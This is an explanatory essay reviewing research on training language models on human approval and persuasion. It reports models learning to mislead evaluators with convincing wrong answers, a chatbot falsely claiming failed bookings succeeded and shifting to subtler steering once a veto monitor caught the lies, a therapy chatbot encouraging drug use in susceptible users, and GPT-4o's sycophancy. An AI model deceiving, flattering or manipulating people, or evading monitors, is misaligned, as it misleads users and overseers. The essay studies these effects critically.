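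Using a reward model to select replies increased persuasion by 2.3 points with open-source models. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for selection to make much difference. This fits the covariance theorems, because selection can only amplify differences that exist among the answers. It also shows that a weak search of this kind may gain very little from a model that answers consistently.

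Selecting for belief change reduced the open-source models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. Other changes that increased persuasion came with larger drops in accuracy. The instruction to use facts lowered the March 2025 GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, and 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which change in its training was responsible.

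The researchers then picked the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22 checkable claims each, instead of the usual 6. Almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

The evidence is against the idea that falsehoods persuade people better than facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones didn't move opinions further. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims. The model runs out of solid ones, and readers don't penalise it for the rest.

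This finding supports the argument about approval, though it is milder than "persuasion rewards lying". A reward that depends only on belief can make answers less accurate without favouring falsehood, if it favours something that a model can supply more easily when it is careless about the truth, such as a large number of claims. But accuracy and persuasion didn't always move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion hardly changed.

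### Against expert persuaders

A shift of nine points is hard to interpret without knowing how far a person could move opinion in the same setting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The participants didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. Many of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift in political opinion, in points out of 100, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

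| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. (The last row comes from a separate analysis, which put the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0.)

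The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

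The AI's advantage extended to a small real decision. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants in the opinion experiments again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an amount too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had also agreed to paid conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people may choose to argue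 about politics with a chatbot for that long.

### Persuading people of the truth

These shifts don't by themselves show that anyone's opinions got worse, because good arguments change minds too. Conspiracy theories make a clearer test, since many of them are false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with a language model led people to doubt the conspiracy theories they believed. Someone who gives up a false theory has changed their beliefs a great deal and is better informed as a result.

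But the same ability works in the other direction, as Costello and colleagues later reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite both works, think that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. How far a reader's beliefs move therefore doesn't show whether they have moved towards the truth, which depends on what the system gains from what it tells her.

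### From opinions to correct answers

We can't assume that these effects would be the same size for an evaluator who judges whether an answer is correct. Support for a tax depends partly on values, so it can't be marked right or wrong. The cause of a headache is a fact that some evaluators can check, so we would expect beliefs about correctness to move less. On the other hand, people often have loyalties that make them reluctant to change their political opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot about her headache doesn't know the answer and has no position to defend, so her beliefs might move more. We can't tell from the political experiments which difference matters more.

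Hackenburg and colleagues provide some direct evidence about whether readers notice errors. They asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also equally strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot. If a company used that feeling as a reward, it would reward both kinds of claim equally.

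This is a weaker test than asking people to mark individual claims as true or false. The participants were having a conversation, not checking facts, and a person may suspect that a claim is wrong without accusing anyone of lying. An annotator with written guidelines and a search engine should do better. But a user who presses thumbs-up after reading an answer is in much the same position as these participants.

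It also matters less for training than for politics that the effects fade. If an opinion returns to where it was after ten months, the conversation may have done little lasting harm. But an evaluator rates an answer a few seconds after reading it, when the effect on their beliefs is largest, so the reward in training would reflect the initial 12.9-point shift and not the later fall to 1.9.

The most important difference is that these models were told to persuade, whereas an oracle would try to persuade only if training on approval led it to.

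## What have experiments with approval-trained models found?

Several research teams have trained language models on approval, without asking them to mislead anyone, and then checked what the models had learned. A critic would expect them to have learned little about people, because a reward model scores the answers during policy optimisation. A policy may therefore get high scores by exploiting the reward model's quirks. Such answers needn't change anyone's mind, and people may think they are bad.

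*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 system that learned to summarise texts. Its reward was based on ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. The system got high scores with summaries that people could barely read.

We can state the objection as an equation:

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) + e(x, y)

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, r is the approval real people would give, and e is the reward model's error. When training raises the average score, either approval or error must have risen. If the critic is right, nearly all of the gain is error. To find out, researchers have to show the trained model's output to people who played no part in training it. In one such test, most of what Dezfouli and colleagues' game-playing program had learned from simulated players also worked on real people. Wen and colleagues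 ran a similar test with written answers.

### Three rewards, two tasks

In the first task, a model answers a question about a story of nearly 4,000 words. It chooses between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then argues for its choice. In the second, it writes a program to solve a problem. Each problem comes with about 34 unit tests, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that the same output could receive.

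| Reward | Questions about stories | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The choice matches the one that several people settled on without a time limit | The program passes every test |
| Human judgement | A person with three minutes thinks the choice is right | A person with ten minutes thinks the program is right |
| Training reward | A reward model's score | The program passes the two easiest tests |

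Developers want correct answers, but they usually measure human judgement and train on a cheaper imitation of it, such as a reward model. For the questions about stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. The other was more general and had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

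The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked code. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This crude rule predicted a person's verdict (correlation 0.59) almost as well as another person's verdict did (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

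Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. Both models are small and now several generations old. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mainly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering students who knew Python. They could look at the story, or run the program on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning. They rated their confidence that each output was correct from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Approval here was therefore a direct report of belief, as in the earlier example with four types of answer.

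### More approval, no more accuracy

Reinforcement learning changed how people judged the models' answers, with little change in how often the models were right. In the table, a false positive is a wrong output that a participant considered correct. Wen and colleagues counted these only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval, points | Participants' wrong verdicts | False positives |
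|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Participants used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of participants, depending on the task and reward, making more mistakes with the trained model.

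Participants' comments show how training changed the story model's arguments. Both versions invented evidence, but the made-up quotations were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training and looked authoritative after it. On a question about the funding of scientific journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which one participant cited as a reason to agree. The trained model also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistake.

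The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. Because participants couldn't follow the code, they relied on tests, and wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a participant wrote. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, participants could easily find the mistake in the untrained model's program but not in the trained model's, even though the untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 27%.

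These results count against the critic. The policy's gains carried over to the participants, including to tests they made up on the spot, even though none of their verdicts had gone into the reward. The policy had adapted to how people check answers, which the reward model and the two-test rule both imitated.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of the models trained on imitated human approval. On questions about the stories, the correctness reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the arguments were unconvincing and participants often said they were unsure.

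Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, which reads a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model. A detector built to catch deliberately trained deception may therefore not catch misleading output that arises unintentionally during training.

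### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue that faults in the code may explain much of this. They posted their critique in December 2025, and ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the original paper, included it in its 2026 blog track.

Another team had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning it. They reproduced the rise in reward and a slight fall in accuracy, but found that their trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The original team's model had already answered B to 88.5% of questions before reinforcement learning began.

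The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after about 480 tokens, or word fragments, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story.

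In most cases, the model couldn't determine which answer was right, and the reward model could never check. The model could still learn to argue well for a guess. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither limitation. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss that this left the reward model unable to check answers.

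They then fixed one of the three settings, the one that used stories and the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

To separate the causes, they cut the story again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so using the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts had already removed the decline seen in the original result.

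Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget and didn't repeat the test with people. They measured how often the repaired model was right, but not how convincing it was when it was wrong. The two can move in opposite directions, and both matter to a reader. The table multiplies the share of wrong answers by the false-positive rate to estimate the share of all answers that would leave a reader believing something false. For the repaired experiment, it uses the original experiment's false-positive rates because nobody has measured new ones.

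| Stories, general reward model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that people believe | False beliefs per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 48% | 46.7% | 22 |
| Original, after training | 50% | 70.2% | 35 |
| Repaired, before training | 51% | 46.7% (assumed) | 24 |
| Repaired, after training | 28% | 70.2% (assumed) | 20 |

Even if training made the remaining errors as persuasive as in the original experiment, the repaired model would leave readers with slightly fewer false beliefs than before, whereas in the original experiment they ended up with many more.

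This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, though they ran only small checks on this task. The result's main weakness is that only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

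Wen's team has replied that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long document against every answer. They accept that the largest AI companies can afford to train on long texts, but point out that popular training software shortens its inputs and that many other developers face the same limit. They still call the deception unintended because they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, though they concede that others could define "unintended" differently.

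Their point about time is fair. Reading one of these stories takes about fifteen minutes, and their participants, who had three minutes with the story, approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. But that doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model, since a company that wanted an oracle to answer questions about a document would let it read the document. The experiment shows that training can make wrong answers more believable to real people when no part of the reward depends on the truth, but not that ordinary RLHF puts models in that position.

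### The susceptible two percent

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that it has already had this effect in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than annotators. One of them, Micah Carroll, also helped run experiments on user feedback.

In those experiments, Williams and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models simulated all the users. Each round of training used ratings of the newest version's conversations, most of which lasted one or two exchanges.

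In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight. The booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

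In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. They rewarded it for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. A third group asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme views. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model almost never showed it. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, produced similar results.

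Bad replies earned rewards because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward them. The experiments tested whether training would lead a model that initially avoided such replies to produce them, and whether this would still happen if few users rewarded them. For the therapy scenario, Williams and colleagues made most users sensible and only 2% susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice.

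A sensible majority of users doesn't protect the susceptible ones, because under the formula for the trained policy, training adjusts the probabilities of answers separately for each question x, and x includes whatever the user has revealed about herself. Suppose that the 2% of users who are susceptible give a harmful reply a reward of 1, everyone else gives it 0, and everybody gives a responsible reply 0.5. If the chatbot can't tell the users apart, the harmful reply gets only 0.02 on average, so training favors the responsible one. If it can, the harmful reply gets 1 from the susceptible users, and training favors it for them. In the training conversations, the susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even without these hints, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

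Annotators are safer than users in this respect because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so only tactics that work on annotators in general can earn reward. Users reveal things about themselves when they ask a chatbot for help.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to stop the harmful replies. Mixing conventional safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto conversations that looked harmful, so that training would ignore them. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about bookings, which the veto model could detect, and instead steered users away from booking more often, which was harder to detect. The veto model is itself an evaluator, so training favours whatever it fails to detect.

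Standard tests missed much of the problem too. On published tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ. The safety examples improved some scores without making the therapist any safer. Tests that don't include the susceptible users' conversations can't be expected to trigger the behaviour.

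The researchers also let one trained model write private reasoning before it replied, which it hadn't done during training. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues hesitate to read this as evidence of a strategy, because earlier research has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

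No one knows how much of this would happen with real users. Williams and colleagues didn't test it on them, partly because exposing people to such chatbots would be unethical. They argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful replies.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o used ratings from real users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025, and by Sunday knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

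OpenAI has published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, a remedy similar to the hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues.

The second explanation followed three days later and was more specific. OpenAI believes that the new reward from users' ratings and the other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple model of the mixture is

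total reward = primary reward + λ × user approval

where λ is the weight on approval. Suppose that an agreeable but wrong answer gets 0.3 less than an honest one from the primary reward and 0.5 more from users. While λ is below 0.6, training favours the honest answer, and above 0.6 it favours the agreeable one. A modest change in the mixture can therefore reverse which answer wins, even if neither the users nor the primary reward has changed.

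Before the release, OpenAI showed the updated model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The company's own tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied largely on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If people rate agreeable answers higher, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts ratings. The expert testers were more useful because they assessed instead whether the model behaved as it should.

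This case was large, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. It changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it didn't report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. Some of the effect may have been flattery that pleased people without changing their beliefs. But OpenAI also described replies that went beyond a friendly tone by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

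The quick reversal is encouraging. OpenAI recognised the fault within two days, partly from users' feedback. A habit that is hard to notice in one reply can be obvious to people who see thousands, and a company can correct it if it checks more than whether the average rating is high.

### Competing for an audience

Companies also want approval from people who aren't asking questions, such as customers and voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages, which made them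 slightly more successful on average.

The models were instructed to be truthful, and they wrote each pitch from a real product description, each statement from a candidate's biography and each post from a news article. The audience saw only the messages, so when one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention, its simulated customers couldn't check the claim.

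Measured bad behaviour increased after training in nine of ten comparisons. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The share of posts containing it rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. One of these posts gave a death toll of 80 where the article had reported at least 78. For Llama, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric increased again. Disinformation in election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. As with the reward models that Shapira and colleagues studied, the effect of rewarding approval depended on what the audience preferred.

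In one comparison, El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience (55.9%). In terms of r̂ = r + e, nearly all of the gain was real approval.

But this result is weak evidence about falsehood. During the same training, the share of Llama's pitches with misleading claims rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or from about 23 to 27 pitches in 1,024. Four extra pitches can't explain why people preferred the trained model 56% of the time, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style. El and Zou add that real customers may know things that a simulated audience doesn't and may punish invented claims, so training on real people's choices could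 be less harmful.

### Who could know the truth

The cases differ in whether the model had the information to give a true answer and whether the source of its reward had the information to recognise one.

| Case | Could the model know? | Could the source of reward check? | Part that real people played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, stories | Rarely | No | Judged the answers after training | No gain in accuracy, and wrong answers more convincing |
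| Chandna and colleagues, stories | Yes | Yes | None in the rerun | Accuracy up from 49% to 72% |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Usually | Only with two easy tests | Judged the programs after training | Little gain in accuracy, and wrong programs more convincing |
| Williams and colleagues, bookings | Yes | No | None | False claims that bookings had succeeded |
| El and Zou, sales | Yes | No | Compared one model's pitches | Slightly more misleading claims |
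| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Often | Often not | Supplied ratings for training | More flattery and agreement |

A model that lacks the facts can't learn to report them, however well its evaluator judges answers. If the model has the facts but the evaluator doesn't, an answer scores no higher for being true, and a false answer scores higher whenever the evaluator likes it more. When Chandna and colleagues gave the facts to both the model and the evaluator, training with an ordinary reward model made the model's answers correct more often. That fits the theorem on amplification, since true answers could now score higher than false ones.

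Giving users better information would also solve the booking problem. If they rated the chatbot after looking for their ticket, they would give a false claim of success a thumbs-down.

It would not solve the therapy problem, in which the chatbot hid no facts from the user. A user who said he wanted to take drugs received encouragement and liked it. Giving him more facts would help only if they changed what he wanted to hear. An evaluator can select for good advice only if they recognise it and prefer it. By design, the simulated users in the therapy scenario did not prefer it, and some of the people who pressed thumbs-up for GPT-4o may not have preferred it either.

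## Can a system that has no plan still be searching for an outcome?

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that a chatbot searches for anything. When the woman with the headache sends her question, the software calculates which word fragment should come next, adds it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It doesn't find out whether she pressed thumbs-up, and it is unchanged when the next person's question arrives. It never has to compare answers by their effect on her, and it may contain nothing that represents her. On this view, a chatbot can produce answers she will believe without searching for them, just as a phrase book can help tourists be understood without searching for ways to do so.

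Some hopes for safe AI rest on this picture. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building *tool AI*, which works out an answer and displays it, as a map program displays a route, and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. An oracle looks like the clearest example of such a tool.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that trained systems do not aim at reward, though people often describe them that way. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to Turner, quotes his reasons, which are that reward shapes the computations inside a system during training and that a system can be shaped by reward without coming to value it. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced animals that like sweet fruit, not animals that work out how many descendants each meal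 will bring. Training on approval might likewise produce a chatbot that habitually sounds sure of itself without aiming to win approval.

All of this may be true of the chatbot without undermining the argument about oracles, which is that training selects answers by the beliefs they produce. That is a claim about how the chatbot came to give its answers. The reply to Turner accepts his two claims as true and important, and its title attributes the pursuit of reward to the researchers who try to make AI more capable. They watch the reward during training and change the system to raise it.

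### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two processes that people call optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries many candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and eventually keeps one. Many search algorithms work like this, and so does natural selection. In *control*, a system gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path and uses its sensors to correct its course on the way.

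Selection is defined by what happens inside the process, but control is defined only by how well a system does in its surroundings, so a controller doesn't need a plan. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature without comparing alternatives, and a plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment even though no part of it seems to represent a target.

Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), describes an even simpler case, the bacterium *E. coli*. It alternates between swimming in a straight line and tumbling, which turns it in a new direction. When it senses that glucose is increasing, it swims for longer and tumbles less. This is enough to bring it to food, although it has no brain and, as far as anyone knows, no memory of where it has been. But if every trail of glucose led to phenol, which poisons it, the bacterium would keep following the trails. Its behaviour leads to food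 only in surroundings like those where the behaviour evolved.

Some researchers use "optimizer" more narrowly, for a system that searches internally through options and scores them against an explicit objective. A chess program meets this definition, since it examines many moves before playing one. These researchers point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything, because people did the optimising when they designed it. Demski agrees about bottle caps but thinks the definition leaves out powerful things such as plants.

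Training on approval is selection. It works by trying out answers and recording how they score, so it needs no theory of how minds work. When the finished chatbot answers a single question, it is more like the bottle cap, because an earlier search shaped it. In a longer conversation, it can work more like a thermostat. If the woman writes back that she is still worried, her reply provides information about the effect of the first answer, which the chatbot can use to adjust the second.

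The distinction between selection and control blurs when a company trains on its users' ratings. In ordinary selection, only the final result matters, and the rejected candidates do no harm. An annotator who reads a bad answer about a headache wastes a minute, but a user with a headache may act on it. Demski considers distinguishing selection from control by whether rejected candidates have real consequences, but he finds counterexamples such as evolution, where every candidate lives a real life. He offers no formal definition and says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

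### Would the answers have been different?

Kenton and colleagues propose a more exact test in *Discovering Agents*. They suggest that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets the most profitable price would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

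Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, so the mouse changes its habit. It passes the test. If the experimenter switched the cheese on a single occasion without warning, the mouse would go right as usual, so a fair test has to give the system a chance to learn of the change.

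This condition matters for machines that have stopped learning. If an engineer replaces a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat will switch on the cooler whenever the room is cold and make it colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But engineers who had known about the cooler would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy doesn't change when its actions begin to have different effects.

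We can run the test on the earlier example, which has four types of answer and two readers, only one of whom can check answers. At β = 10, well-argued falsehoods make up 52% of answers after training with the reader who can't check, and 0.3% after training with the reader who can. The training process therefore passes the test, because it produces a different policy when answers affect belief differently.

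We can test a policy trained with the first reader by freezing it and giving it to the second. The table compares its results with those of a model that had no such training and a model trained on the second reader's ratings.

| Policy, tried on the reader who can check | Accuracy | Her average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 0.57 |
| Trained on the reader who can't check, then frozen | 47% | 0.52 |
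| Trained on the reader who can check | 97% | 0.76 |

The frozen policy keeps producing arguments that she sees through, like the bacterium following a trail that leads to phenol, even though she likes its answers less than the untrained model's. A system that was itself trying to win her approval would have stopped making those arguments.

A second experiment can show what a system adapts for. If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Similarly, if evaluators rated answers by rolling dice, every answer would have the same average reward, and training would not systematically favour any of them, whatever they led people to believe. In ordinary training on approval, then, evaluators' beliefs are a means to their approval.

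### Dividing the work between parts

The result is less clear when a reward model supplies the scores. The reward model is fixed during policy optimisation, so training would produce the same policy even if all the policy's future readers changed their habits. Training therefore seems to adapt the policy to a piece of software.

Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem in the recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, whose reward is predicted clicks. If developers fitted the user model to records of past clicks, as is common, then different reactions to the posts would have led to different records, a different model and different recommendations. The system as a whole is therefore adapting to how posts influence people. The diagram omits this route because it shows one decision by a finished system, not how developers built it.

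They conclude that reading incentives from a diagram is reliable only when changing one part of the world doesn't change the rules that govern the other parts, except the rules for making decisions. This is a significant concession because Everitt is an author of both papers. The limitation also applies directly to RLHF, in which developers fit the reward model to people's reactions.

Another of their examples shows how a modeller can miss a search by looking at the parts separately. In *actor–critic* learning, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each possible action would bring. A second, the actor, simply takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic is rewarded for accurate predictions, so a diagram with the critic as its sole agent implies that nothing in the system has an incentive to influence the world. But together the two components choose actions for the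 reward they bring, and a simpler diagram that merges them shows this incentive. RLHF divides the work similarly, between a reward model that predicts approval and a policy that adapts to the predictions.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. The test needs a diagram in which some variables are *mechanisms*, the rules by which the others behave, such as the mouse's habit of going right. A modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the test finds an agent in one drawing but not the other. The paper also calls the test theoretical rather than practical. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on what else the modeller includes.

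These are good reasons not to use the test to divide the world into agents and non-agents. The argument about oracles depends only on the comparison from the shopkeeper example, which checks whether the favoured answers change when the readers do. Researchers can make that comparison without drawing a diagram. Liang and colleagues made roughly this kind of comparison with two shopping chatbots, as did Dezfouli and colleagues with their adversaries, and in both cases the policies differed.

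A factory that makes bottle caps would also pass this test, because its engineers would design other caps if bottles had square necks. So passing shows only what a product has been fitted to, and can't be a sign of danger. There is no reason to worry that caps fit bottles, but approval-trained answers fit what evaluators will believe, which may or may not be true.

### After the training stops

It matters for safety whether the search ends when training does. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes learning from acting on what one has learned. A person does both at once, but an AI system with a training cut-off only acts on what it has learned after its release. An oracle frozen at the cut-off can't discover a new way to win approval, however many people use it. Testers can also examine it knowing that it won't change while they work.

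Demski also suggests that a system that optimises strongly without searching internally could be badly misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. He adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to say this with confidence.

Some chatbot companies train each new version on users' ratings of the previous one, so the series keeps learning even though each version is fixed while people use it. If users became better at noticing flattery, the current version would not adjust, but the next would be trained on ratings that reflected the change.

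### What a model may know about its reader

Training on approval can work without any representation of the reader, but it can also produce one. If all evaluators like the same things, a general habit such as sounding sure is enough to win approval. But when they differ, as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did, training favours any computation that helps tell them apart. Even then, responding to a cue takes far less than a model of a mind, as the bacterium's response to glucose shows.

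Before anyone rates its answers, a language model has learned to continue an enormous quantity of human writing, in which people flatter, persuade, see through one another and explain how they did it. It may therefore already have some computations about its evaluators that a reward could strengthen, whereas a robot that begins with random movements has none. This weakens the comparison with evolution, because natural selection began with organisms that had no concept of descendants, while RLHF begins with a model that can already write about approval.

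A frozen language model might pass the adaptation test. Kenton and colleagues remark that people pass easily, partly because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. An experimenter can also tell a chatbot this. Suppose a developer freezes a model and adds a note to its instructions saying that its readers are neurologists who will compare each answer with a brain scan before rating it. If the model's answers about headaches become more careful, it has adapted to a description of new consequences without retraining.

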